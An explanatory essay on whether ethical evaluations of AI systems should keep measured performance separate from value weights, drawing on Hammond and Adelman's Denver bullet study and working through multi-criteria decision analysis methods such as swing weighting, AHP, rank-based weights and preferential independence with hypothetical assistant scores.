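# Should ethical evaluations of AI separate measured performance from value weights?

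## Facts, weights and overall judgments

An ethical evaluation of an AI system tests how well the system behaves by some moral standard. For example, it might test whether the system helps people do harm or treats some users worse than others. Developers run such evaluations before they release a model, and outside researchers use them to compare models. Most evaluations end in a verdict, usually a score or a ranking, which evaluators can reach in two ways. They can show judges what the system did and ask for one overall rating, or they can measure several aspects of the behavior separately, ask people how much each aspect matters, and combine the measurements with those weights by a fixed rule. The second method comes from decision analysis, a field that developed around choices with several conflicting objectives.

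In a hypothetical test, two AI assistants each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Assistant A helps with 8 of the harmful requests and refuses 3 of the legitimate ones. Assistant B helps with 2 of the harmful requests and refuses 20 of the legitimate ones. Which assistant is ethically better?

A careful tester can establish those four numbers, and a second tester can check them by repeating the work. Further research could show more, such as what people did with the harmful answers or what happened to the patient whose nurse got no reply. But somebody would still have to judge how bad it is to give a harmful answer and how bad it is to refuse wrongly before weighing six fewer harmful answers against seventeen more wrongful refusals.

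An attribute is one respect in which testers assess a system. The attributes in the example are the share of harmful requests the assistant helps with and the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A performance score is a system's measured level on one attribute, regardless of how much that attribute matters. Assistant B's performance score on wrongful refusals is 20 percent. A weight is the value of moving one attribute from the worst to the best end of a stated range, relative to the value of moving the other attributes across their own ranges. Suppose the range for harmful help runs from 10 percent down to zero, and the range for wrongful refusals from 20 percent down to zero. Someone who gives harmful help twice the weight then believes that eliminating ten harmful answers per hundred harmful requests is worth twice as much as eliminating twenty wrongful refusals per hundred legitimate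 requests. "Safety matters more than helpfulness" is not a weight, because it doesn't specify how much of each is at stake.

### Who should judge what

Psychologists were studying this division long before AI assistants existed. Kenneth Hammond (1917–2015) studied how people combine several pieces of information into one judgment, and he applied his methods to real policy disputes. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that his collaborator Leonard Adelman later concluded from those disputes that social policies contain three kinds of judgment. Factual judgments concern what is the case or what will happen, value judgments concern what ought to be, and evaluative judgments combine facts and values into a final decision.

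Adelman also argued that technical experts should be responsible for the factual judgments and policy makers for the value judgments. He wanted the evaluative judgment to depend more on a method than on a person. Analysts can build quantitative models of both the facts and the values, then combine them with the same calculation for every alternative. The people involved should also get feedback on what their judgments imply before a decision is made.

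The sociologist Allan Mazur, writing with Marino and Becker in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, uses a nuclear power plant to illustrate the difference between facts and values. How many cancers a year the plant will cause in the population exposed to its radiation is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but no study of radiation can determine how many cancers a year people should accept in exchange for the plant's electricity. MacCoun (1998), reviewing how bias enters the interpretation of research, asked scientists who speak out in public to make clear whether they are asserting a fact or a value. "The death penalty has no marginal deterrent effect" asserts a fact, and "the death penalty degrades human life" asserts a value. An expert might say both in one interview, but expertise in criminology supports only the claim about deterrence.

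Talk about AI systems is full of sentences that do both jobs at once. "This assistant is unsafe" contains a factual claim about how often the assistant gives harmful answers and a value claim that this is too often. Two people can disagree about the sentence while agreeing on the rate, or agree on the sentence while having quite different rates in mind. (Whether anyone can measure the rate without bringing in values, given that somebody must first decide which requests count as harmful, is a serious objection and needs its own treatment.)

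Adelman's division of labor is also easier to apply in a city than in an AI company, because a city council has a mandate to say what the city wants. With an AI assistant, nobody has an obvious mandate to set the weights for everyone else, whether they are users, paying customers, regulators, or third parties who may be harmed by its misuse.

### The Denver bullet study

In 1976 Hammond and Adelman published the best-known attempt to put the division into practice. The Denver Police Department had decided in 1974 to change its handgun ammunition. Supporters argued that conventional round-nosed bullets had too little "stopping effectiveness", the ability to incapacitate a person so that he or she cannot fire back at the police or anyone else. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, saying that it flattened on impact and so would penetrate less, stop people more reliably and be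 less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others disputed this, calling the new bullets outlawed "dum-dums" that caused worse injuries than round-nosed ones. There were public hearings, and both sides looked for ballistics experts to support them.

Researchers could obtain facts about bullets at the time. In 1973, the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice funded a project in which the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories studied the effects of police ammunition on its targets. The project led to the institute's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*. The laboratories were also responsible for drafting guidelines for selecting ammunition, which required more than measurement because recommending a police bullet depends on some view of what the police should be able to do with it.

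Hammond and Adelman thought the Denver argument had gone wrong in much this way. The disputants were arguing for and against particular bullets, which mixes the question of what a bullet should accomplish with the question of what a given bullet does. A person who backs one bullet in such an argument never has to reveal which consideration decided the choice. In their view, the policy makers had become unqualified ballistics experts and the ballistics experts had become poor policy makers, though neither group had intended to.

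Hammond and Adelman first asked the policy makers which features of a bullet mattered to them, leaving aside the merits of any particular bullet. The policy makers' answers yielded three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each dimension. Finally, they weighted the three dimensions equally and combined the weights with the experts' ratings. This identified a bullet that had greater stopping effectiveness than the department's standard one and was less likely to injure or to threaten bystanders. The police department and the Denver City Council accepted the bullet, and it went into service.

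Dhami and Mumpower write that the experts' ratings of serious injury and of harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded, so a bullet's rating on one would almost determine its rating on the other. But their physical explanation relates harm to bystanders to how far the bullet penetrates, and stopping effectiveness, rather than serious injury, to the width of the entry wound. This leaves some doubt about which two sets of ratings moved together.

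If injury and bystander harm were the two dimensions that measured nearly the same thing, then equal weights gave that one thing roughly two thirds of the total and stopping effectiveness one third. A council might well want that balance, but it should know that equal weights produce it.

The case shows that the procedure is workable. Officials in the middle of a bitter public dispute could say what they cared about, experts could rate bullets without settling the policy, and both the police and the council accepted the result. The case also shows that people arguing over options can overlook a good one. One side cared most about stopping a gunman and the other about limiting injuries, and another bullet did better than the old one on both counts.

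But the chosen bullet beat the standard bullet on all three dimensions, so any set of positive weights would have ranked it higher. Weights could only matter in choosing among the other candidates, where a gain on one dimension might mean a loss on another. Assistants A and B are each better than the other on one attribute, so their ranking depends entirely on the weights. The Denver case offers little reassurance about how well people set weights in that situation.

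The study also had no comparison group. Nobody gave the same ratings to a second set of officials and asked them simply to pick a bullet, so we cannot tell from the study whether they would have picked a worse one. Acceptance by the police and the council is evidence that the procedure settled the dispute, which matters a good deal in politics, but it is not evidence of how the bullet later performed in the street. The favorable accounts also come from people close to the study. Adelman was drawing lessons from his own work, and Mumpower had published with both him and Hammond.

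### When experts will not separate the two

Mazur tried something similar in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in the late 1970s, with a more mixed result. Citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota opposed new lines, partly because they feared that the electromagnetic fields were dangerous. Marino and Becker were the leading technical critics of the lines, and four other experts were closely associated with the view that the fields were harmless. Mazur wrote to all six as a neutral referee (Marino and Becker became his co-authors only afterwards) and asked them to help list the disputed facts separately from the question of whether to build.

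In their first list, Marino and Becker asserted that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from these lines probably will, and that nobody can show those effects to be free of hazard. The opposing experts complained, with some justice, that no evidence could count against this, because refuting it would require proving that no effect of any kind exists. Marino and Becker then rewrote the list to assert that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a given design would differ from an unexposed group in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behavior. They named measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third wanted it to be more specific, and the fourth did not comment.

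The exchange removed one disagreement altogether. Marino and Becker had believed that an opponent thought biological effects were impossible, but the opponent told Mazur that he did not. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

Mazur had hoped to go on to a "science court", a proposed procedure in which opposing experts argue the facts before scientifically trained judges, but the experts who defended the lines declined as a group. Some of them thought a public hearing would lend their critics credibility. The facts could be separated from the policy, but not everyone was willing to argue about the facts alone.

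Many claims in AI evaluation resemble the items in the first list. For example, "This model can produce dangerous content" is true of nearly every model, and no test could refute it. A claim such as "This model gives usable help with more than 5 of these 100 requests, under these settings" is worth testing because it might be false.

### Decomposed scoring and holistic judgment

Decomposed scoring, as in the Denver example, means judging each attribute separately and combining the results by a stated rule, usually a weighted sum. Holistic judgment means making one overall rating or choice without a stated combining rule. A person who reads answers from two assistants and clicks on the better one is making a holistic judgment, even if they considered several things in choosing.

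Rubrics and LLM judges don't fit neatly into this division. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response, often with points attached, such as five for withholding the dangerous detail, two for pointing the user to proper help, and minus three for a lecture. A grader who marks each line and adds up the points is doing decomposed scoring, but the points are rough weights chosen by whoever wrote the rubric, perhaps without asking anyone the system affects. An LLM judge is a language model that evaluators use to grade the output of AI systems. They can ask it for a single mark out of ten or have it apply a rubric line by line.

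The main argument for decomposed scoring is that it lets people see what they disagree about. In what Hammond's tradition calls "false agreement", two judges reach similar verdicts by different policies, which can happen when the factors they consider are correlated. In "false disagreement", they share a policy but apply it inconsistently and so reach different verdicts. A pair of overall ratings cannot expose either problem. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* shows how separating facts from values can clarify a dispute. The experts fell into a permissive and a restrictive camp on 15 gun policies but appeared to agree on what gun policy should achieve, which suggests that better evidence on the effects of those policies might bring them closer. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argue in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that combining facts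 and values wastes knowledge and creates unnecessary disputes. Separate scores can also be reused. A children's hospital and a security firm could take the same measurements of Assistants A and B, apply their own weights, and reasonably choose different assistants.

One argument for holistic judgment is that a rule can combine only the attributes somebody thought to include, whereas a person who reads the whole conversation may notice that a refusal was kind, or that a correct answer was cruel to the person who asked. Hammond argued that most judgment mixes intuition and analysis, and that the right mixture depends on the task. He also adopted his teacher Egon Brunswik's observation that intuition is seldom exactly right but seldom very wrong, while analysis is often exactly right but occasionally wildly wrong. If an evaluator leaves out an important attribute or reverses a weight, the calculation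 can rank a dreadful system first, and a judge who had simply read its answers might have caught the mistake.

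## How scores and weights produce a ranking

The calculation that combines measurements with weights is short enough to do on paper. Its usual form is the additive model, in which a system's total value is the sum of its weighted values on the separate attributes:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), or V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) for short

The x's are performance scores, such as a refusal rate of 4 percent. Each attribute has its own value function v, which turns a performance score into a value from 0 (the worst end of the attribute's range) to 1 (the best end). Each attribute also has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. A system's total therefore also runs from 0, if it is at the worst end of every range, to 1, if it is at the best end of every range.

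Only the x's come from testing. The v's and w's describe what somebody wants. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British civil servants, divides the work much as Adelman proposed, with subject-matter experts advising on performance and "decision stakeholders" supplying the preferences. (Adding the results is legitimate only under preferential independence, the condition that tradeoffs between some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others.)

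The table gives performance scores for three hypothetical assistants, unrelated to the pair compared earlier, with the value of each score in brackets. The value functions in this example are linear, so a score halfway along its range has a value of 0.5.

| Attribute | Range, worst to best | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 10% to 0% | 2% (0.8) | 6% (0.4) | 4% (0.6) |
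| Legitimate requests refused | 20% to 0% | 16% (0.2) | 4% (0.8) | 10% (0.5) |
| Answers with a factual error | 10% to 0% | 3% (0.7) | 5% (0.5) | 4% (0.6) |

No assistant in the table beats another on all three attributes, so the ranking depends on the weights. The new Denver bullet, by contrast, beat the old one on every attribute.

Suppose a hospital administrator gives harmful help a weight of 0.5, wrongful refusals 0.3 and factual errors 0.2. Assistant A's total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.60. C gets 0.57 and B gets 0.54. Her colleague, who hears daily from nurses the assistant has refused to help, gives the same attributes weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With those weights, B gets 0.62, C 0.55 and A 0.48. The order reverses, although both of them accept every number in the table.

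Only the differences between totals mean anything. For the administrator, A is as far ahead of C as C is of B. But she can't conclude that A is 11 percent better than B, because a total of zero only marks the worst end of ranges that somebody chose.

### Break-even weights

The administrator and her colleague agree about factual errors and divide the remaining 0.8 differently. Somewhere between their two positions A and B must tie. If w is the weight on harmful help, wrongful refusals get 0.8 − w, and the totals are:

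V(A) = 0.8w + 0.2(0.8 − w) + 0.14 = 0.30 + 0.6w

V(B) = 0.4w + 0.8(0.8 − w) + 0.10 = 0.74 − 0.4w

These are equal when w is 0.44. Above that A wins, and below it B wins.

C also totals 0.564 at that point, because its performance scores are halfway between A's and B's on all three attributes. With linear value functions, its total is halfway between theirs whatever the weights, so C can tie for first place but never win outright.

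The break-even point is easier to debate in percentage points, because few people have an opinion about whether a weight should be 0.44. A weight of 0.44 over a range of ten points makes each point of harmful help worth 0.044. The remaining 0.36 over a range of twenty makes each point of wrongful refusals worth 0.018. A therefore ranks above B for anyone who thinks that one more harmful answer per hundred harmful requests is worse than about 2.4 more wrongful refusals per hundred legitimate ones. The administrator's rate is about 3.3 and her colleague's is 1.2.

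*Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact way to calculate how far each weight can move before the ranking changes. Analysts had often done this by altering the weights by hand or searching step by step for the limits. Because the weights must add up to 1, changing one means changing at least one other. If the administrator lowers her weight on harmful help and shares the difference between the other two attributes in their existing proportions, A and B tie when that weight is 0.41 instead of 0.44. An evaluator who reports a break-even weight should say how the other weights changed.

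Analysts can vary the performance scores the same way. The Government Analysis Function recommends changing one input at a time to its highest and lowest plausible value, then trying combinations, and watching mainly for changes in the ranking. In the example, suppose testers sent each assistant 100 harmful requests, and A had fulfilled three instead of two. With the administrator's weights, A would drop from 0.60 to 0.55, behind C. C can win here because it no longer lies exactly halfway between the others. A difference of one request in 100 could easily come from which requests the testers happened to pick, so the administrator has less reason to be sure of A than she would from the totals alone.

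### Curved value functions

A linear value function implies that cutting wrongful refusals from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth as much as cutting them from 10 percent to zero. This is often implausible. Nurses may stop using an assistant that wrongly refuses one request in five but put up with one that wrongly refuses one in ten.

Suppose the administrator thinks the first cut is worth three times as much as the second. Ten percent now has a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5. If value changes linearly on either side of that point, A's 16 percent is worth 0.3 and B's 4 percent is worth 0.9. Her weights stay the same because the two ends of the range have not moved. C now comes first with 0.645, ahead of A with 0.63 and B with 0.57. If her colleague accepts the same curve, C also comes first under his weights, but narrowly, with 0.675 against 0.67 for B and 0.53 for A. The administrator and her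 colleague, who had opposite rankings, now both choose C without changing their weights.

A curve that bends the other way would put C at a disadvantage. A hospital might trust an assistant only if it almost never refused a proper question, so nearly all the value would come from the last few percentage points. C would then fall below the halfway point between A and B, and would come last whenever A and B tied.

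The additive model permits all of these curves because it requires only that the analyst convert each score to a value before adding. The Government Analysis Function suggests finding a curve by asking for midpoints. The analyst asks which refusal rate splits the improvement from 20 percent to zero into two equally valuable parts. An answer of 10 percent is consistent with a straight line. The administrator should answer about 13 percent. The analyst then asks for the midpoint of each part and joins the points with straight lines, which is usually accurate enough. People only have to say when two improvements seem equally valuable to them, without putting a number on how much they value either.

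In the guide's example, increasing a crisis response service's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value on a 100-point scale, while increasing it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. An evaluator who uses raw percentages without asking anyone has also chosen a value function, one in which equal increases always add equal value.

### Asking people for weights

People don't usually think of their preferences as numerical weights, so the administrator's weights have to be elicited. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) reviews the main procedures for doing this. If the administrator's considered preferences correspond to weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the ranges in the table, a sound procedure should recover those weights from correct answers to its questions.

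In the simplest procedure, the decision-maker rates the importance of each attribute from 0 to 100. In a variant called point allocation, she divides 100 points among the attributes. Riabacke and colleagues cite a comparison in which direct ratings were more reliable, since people dividing points also have to keep track of how many are left.

Neither question has a correct answer, because neither includes the range from the worst option to the best on each criterion. The Government Analysis Function calls setting weights without these ranges "simple weighting" and rejects it as invalid. Stakeholders may give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the options barely differ on it.

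If the analyst instead measures from the worst to the best level among the three assistants, the ranges become 6 to 2 percent for harmful help, 16 to 4 percent for refusals and 5 to 3 percent for errors. The administrator's weights must then change, even though her preferences have not. The move from 6 to 2 percent covers four tenths of the old range, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on the old scale. The other two moves are worth 0.18 and 0.04. Rescaled to add up to 1, her weights become 0.476, 0.429 and 0.095, and with linear value functions her ranking stays the same. If her colleague kept his weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the new ranges, all three assistants would tie, although B clearly won on the old ones.

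Swing weighting accounts for each measure's range by having the administrator compare improvements from the worst level to the best. The analyst describes an assistant at the worst level on every measure: it fulfills 10 percent of harmful requests, refuses 20 percent of legitimate ones and makes factual errors in 10 percent of its answers. The administrator picks harmful help as the measure she would most like to move to its best level, and it gets 100 points. She then rates the other two moves, or swings, against that one. She gives refusals 60 points, meaning that swing is worth 60 percent as much to her as the first, and gives errors 40. Dividing each number by the sum, 200, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

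When there are many attributes, analysts assign weights in stages. Suppose harmful help has a weight of 0.5, and the administrator splits it into cyberattacks and weapons, weighted 0.25 and 0.75 within that group. Their weights in the final sum are then 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The older SMART method gives the least important attribute 10 points and rates the others upward from there. Critics objected that SMART ignored the attributes' ranges, so a later version, SMARTS, added swing weighting.

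Tradeoff questions avoid importance ratings altogether. The analyst describes two assistants that differ on only two attributes. The first never helps with harmful requests but refuses 20 percent of legitimate ones, and the second fulfills 10 percent of harmful requests but refuses nothing legitimate. The administrator prefers the first. How much worse could it get on harmful requests before she no longer cared which one she had? Her correct answer is 4 percent, because at that level it keeps six tenths of a swing worth 0.5, which is 0.3, exactly what the second assistant gains on refusals. For harmful help against factual errors her correct answer is 6 percent. (If her value function for harmful help were curved, the analyst would have to convert both answers through the curve first.)

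Those two answers, together with the requirement that the weights add up to 1, determine all three weights. A third question, which trades refusals against errors, checks them. She should be indifferent at a refusal rate of about 6.7 percent, and if she says 15 percent, at least one of her answers is wrong. For N attributes, Riabacke and colleagues count N − 1 judgments as the minimum and N(N − 1) for a full consistency check, or 9 and 90 for ten attributes. They consider the method harder for people than swing weighting. However, its questions are the closest of all these to the choice the evaluator will eventually have to make.

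In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), developed by Thomas Saaty, a person compares criteria in pairs, judging, for example, whether avoiding harmful help is equally important as avoiding wrongful refusals, moderately more important, or strongly more important. The method converts each judgment to a number from 1 to 9 and calculates the weights that best fit all the answers. Suppose the administrator's answers convert to 2 for harmful help against refusals, 2 for refusals against errors, and 3 for harmful help against errors. These are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that the third should be 2 × 2 = 4. The resulting weights are about 0.54 for harmful help, 0.30 for refusals and 0.16 for errors, with a consistency ratio of about 0.01. By convention, a ratio under 0.10 is acceptable.

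*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) uses AHP to set priorities between a model's usefulness and two kinds of fairness. Independence requires that predictions not depend on group membership, and separation requires equal error rates across groups. The paper argues that AHP is better than direct weighting because comparing every pair of criteria gives more consistent and reliable weights. The Government Analysis Function's guide is more critical of AHP, warning that it tolerates inconsistent preferences, with unpredictable consequences, and that its standard form supports neither value functions nor swing weighting.

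Both assessments can be right. Making several comparisons tends to average out an error in any one of them. But if the analyst asks which attribute is "more important" without giving the ranges, the administrator's answers can be consistent and still not establish how much ten points of harmful help are worth. AHP gives usable weights for the additive model only if each comparison is between two stated swings.

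*A Clinician-Configurable FAHP-Based Ensemble Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* uses "fuzzy" AHP, which treats each verbal answer as a spread of numbers. Its main configuration gives a weight of 0.7646 to sensitivity (the share of real disease that a model catches), 0.1464 to specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and 0.0890 to precision (the share of its alarms that are right). The researchers fixed these weights before they looked at the test results, which is good practice, and the consistency ratio was a comfortably acceptable 0.079. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, the weights also mean that one extra point of sensitivity offsets a loss of about five points of specificity. Radiologists could agree or disagree with that trade-off, and they can't use the consistency ratio to decide whether it is right.

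The least demanding procedure asks only for a ranking and lets a formula do the rest. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys these formulas. Rank sum gives the top of three attributes 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1, then divides by the total. Rank reciprocal uses 1, 1/2 and 1/3 instead. The rank-order centroid averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, which for the attribute in place i of N works out as

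wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

If the administrator ranks harmful help first, refusals second and errors third, she gets these weights:

| Formula | Harmful help | Refusals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

A correct ranking here means only that the first swing is worth more than the second and the second more than the third. With linear value functions, A scores highest under all three formulas. But someone whose real weights were 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 would rank the swings the same way and prefer B, by 0.586 to 0.526. A scores higher under 80 percent of the sets of weights that fit this ranking, and B under the other 20 percent. Some methods in Danielson's survey report such percentages in place of a single set of weights. This seems more honest when people have supplied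 only a ranking, though it treats every set of weights that fits the ranking as equally plausible.

Researchers usually test the formulas on simulated decisions. They invent "true" weights, give a formula only their order, and count how often it still finds the best option. The centroid did well in early tests. Danielson reports that later formulas beat it, especially ones that also use the rough size of the gaps between ranks. He helped develop several of those, but he also cites a 2024 review by Chergui and Jiménez-Martín that reached the same view about the best of the gap-based formulas. Simulations can't show whether real people's weights resemble the invented ones.

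### Weights that nobody chose

Evaluators who don't ask anyone for weights still use them, commonly through standardization. Because attributes come in different units, evaluators often convert each performance score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then add the results with equal weights. One standard deviation on any attribute then counts as much as one standard deviation on every other, so the method is less neutral than it seems.

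A, B and C tie exactly with linear value functions and equal weights of one third on the ranges in the table. If the evaluator standardizes the scores first, A wins easily. The three assistants have similar factual error rates (3, 4 and 5 percent), so a small difference becomes large when measured in standard deviations. After standardization, one percentage point of factual errors counts twice as much as one percentage point of harmful help and six times as much as one of wrongful refusals.

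Those rates also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose a fourth assistant, D, fulfills 10 percent of harmful requests, refuses 10 percent of legitimate ones and makes errors in 10 percent of its answers. D is not a serious option, since B beats it on every attribute. But adding D widens the spread of harmful help and of errors, so both count for less, and B moves ahead of A even though neither system's results have changed.

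Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) standardized in this way in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, though their study is otherwise unusually open about its weights. They looked for sets of policies to reduce three harms of generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the policies, including 31 for political manipulation alone, which can be combined into more than two billion sets. A search algorithm tried out sets and recombined the better ones. Each set's total had three components. A language model, prompted to match human ratings, judged how far the policies would reduce the harm in written scenarios. The researchers rated cost themselves, as an expert panel, and members of the public rated how much they wanted each policy.

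The weights greatly changed the size of the best sets. When only harm reduction counted, the best sets contained 11 policies on average, some of which the panel had judged legally or technically impossible. When harm reduction got half the weight, they contained about five. When the three components had equal weights, they contained one or two, and the predicted fall in severity was 1.28 points on a five-point scale instead of 1.76. Barnett and colleagues argue that users should state their tradeoffs in advance because this is more accountable than choosing among results afterward.

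But their weights apply to standardized measures. They drew 1,000 random sets of policies for each harm, recorded the average and spread of each measure, and rescaled the measures "so they can be treated equally". One standard deviation of cost among random sets then counts as much as one standard deviation of public support, although no expert or member of the public had said that it should.

The spreads also depend partly on how each score is calculated. The cost of a set is a sum, so it varies a lot with the number of policies in the set. Public support is an average, so it varies little from one random set to another. In sets of seven policies, the typical size in a trial run for political manipulation, average support varies only about a third as much as support for single policies. A set of one or two very popular policies can therefore lie several standard deviations above a typical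 set in support, which probably helps explain why equal weights favored such small sets. A user who instead weighted the swing from no cost to the highest cost a government would accept might have got quite different advice.

Other methods derive the weights from the data. The entropy method gives more weight to attributes on which the options differ more. CRITIC does the same but also gives less weight to attributes that duplicate one another. MEREC weights each attribute by how much the totals change when the analyst removes it. *Predicting BRICS NIFTY50 returns using XAI and S.A.F.E AI lens*, a 2025 comparison of six models for forecasting stock returns, uses MEREC to weight seven criteria, including both mean squared error and its square root. Those two always rank models identically, so the list counts one property twice even before weighting. Danielson objects to all these methods because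 they measure how informative an attribute is rather than its value. He would use them as a starting point, or when there is nobody to ask for weights.

Weighting ethical attributes by how much they vary can produce alarming results. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes this method for testing autonomous weapons in far more simulated situations than people could judge one by one. The paper argues that if casualties are high in every scenario, and so vary little, they contribute less to the decision and should get less weight. Casualties that vary little do help less in telling the scenarios apart, but giving them less weight for that reason is ethically backwards, since casualties that stay high whatever anyone does are a reason to doubt all the options.

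Their worked example has two attributes, force protection and proportionality (whether the force used is in proportion to its purpose), and asks in which of two scenarios the weapon would do better. Scenario 1 averages 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. The data are synthetic. Three formulas give three sets of weights:

| Formula | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
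|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Information gain, with an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Information gain, from data alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The break-even weight on force protection is 6/13, or about 0.46, so the second formula reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgment should enter the calculation, since only the second formula uses an expert's estimates. But the expert never says how much proportionality matters. The formula compares the expert's estimates with the simulated results and gives more weight to the attribute on which they differ more. If the expert's estimates for proportionality had matched the simulated results exactly, proportionality would have received zero weight.

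The first formula has a different problem. Akay and colleagues say an attribute should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for all courses of action. But their formula gives the most weight to those attributes, because it uses entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal.

They defend the method by assuming that a decision maker has approved each measure and that its scale already reflects how much that ethical dimension matters. If so, the decision maker has already done the weighting, and adding weights derived from the data will distort it. They also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method to derive its own weights and then decide whether to fire at a target, which would make a very serious decision depend on the variance of a simulation.

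### Published uses on AI systems

Most published applications choose among predictive models. *AHP–Gaussian To Enhance Model Selection Based On Multiple Fairness Criteria*, by Minatel, dos Santos and colleagues, uses a variant of AHP to find the model that best combines several definitions of fairness. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) offer a more general framework. They imagine a medical institution choosing among ten simulated diagnostic models that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They rank the models under four sets of weights, meant to reflect realistic settings, and with five methods of combining the scores. They then vary the weights to see how the rankings change.

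Comparing methods is useful because two evaluators with the same scores and weights can still disagree about how to combine them. Besides the weighted sum and AHP, Olabanjo and Honenberger use TOPSIS, which compares each option's distance from an ideal option with its distance from a worst one. VIKOR balances an option's overall shortfall against its largest single shortfall, and PROMETHEE compares the options two at a time on each attribute.

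Such rules can produce different rankings, as the running example shows. With linear value functions and the administrator's weights, the weighted sum puts A first. Another rule ranks the assistants by their straight-line distance from an ideal assistant that combines the best level found on each attribute. This puts C first at 0.14, followed by A at 0.18 and B at 0.20, because C has no large shortfall on any attribute. TOPSIS also counts the distance from the worst case, which puts A first again, with a score of 0.53 to C's 0.50.

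The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports on a structured pre-deployment assessment of 13 radiology AI models from the company Aidoc, covering 88,645 exams over two years. A hospital could use measurements like these in any of the five methods, but it would still need to find out which trade-offs its own staff and patients would accept.

Some values may also be unsuitable for trade-offs. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) treats dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy as limits. An evaluator may not give them a weight of zero and, before calculating totals, should exclude or reconsider any system that falls below a minimum on one of them. The framework then varies the weights in a healthcare scenario to find the thresholds at which accuracy outweighs privacy or fairness. The Government Analysis Function also allows absolute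 minimums but warns against making them stricter than necessary.

That warning applies to the three assistants. The administrator's colleague, using weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and linear value functions, prefers B, which fulfills 6 percent of harmful requests. If the hospital rules that no assistant may fulfill more than 5 percent, B is excluded and he chooses C, which scores 0.55 to A's 0.48. If the limit were 6 percent, he would still choose B. Because one percentage point changes his choice, the hospital should have to defend its limit as carefully as he defends his weights.

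## When a weighted sum is valid

The hospital administrator and her colleague disagreed about weights, but both let the analyst add the weighted values. Adding assumes that a given improvement on one attribute contributes the same amount to the total regardless of the levels of the others, which is false for some attributes.

Suppose an evaluator compares assistants that answer health questions and scores them on accuracy and on persuasiveness, meaning the share of readers who believe the answer. Persuasiveness is good in an accurate assistant and bad in an inaccurate one. In the table, 100 readers each ask one question.

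| Accuracy | Readers persuaded | Left with a true belief | Left with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 30% | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Most people would want an accurate assistant to persuade 80 readers rather than 20, and an inaccurate one to persuade 20 rather than 80. No additive model can produce both rankings, because its value function for persuasiveness would have to give 80 a higher value than 20 in the first case and a lower value in the second. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a persuasiveness score of 80 would still add the same amount to the total whether or not the assistant is accurate.

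### Preferential independence

Preferential independence rules out such cases. It requires that a person's preferences among systems that differ only within a group of attributes stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. If a and b are two sets of levels for the group, and c and d are two sets of levels for the other attributes, then a person who finds (a, c) at least as good as (b, c) must also find (a, d) at least as good as (b, d). *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) defines attributes as *mutually* preferentially independent when this holds for every possible group.

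Persuasiveness fails the independence condition when checked on its own. *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2003) gives the more everyday example of a gourmet who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Checking attributes one at a time isn't enough, though, because a person can want less of every bad thing and still make trade-offs between them that no sum can represent.

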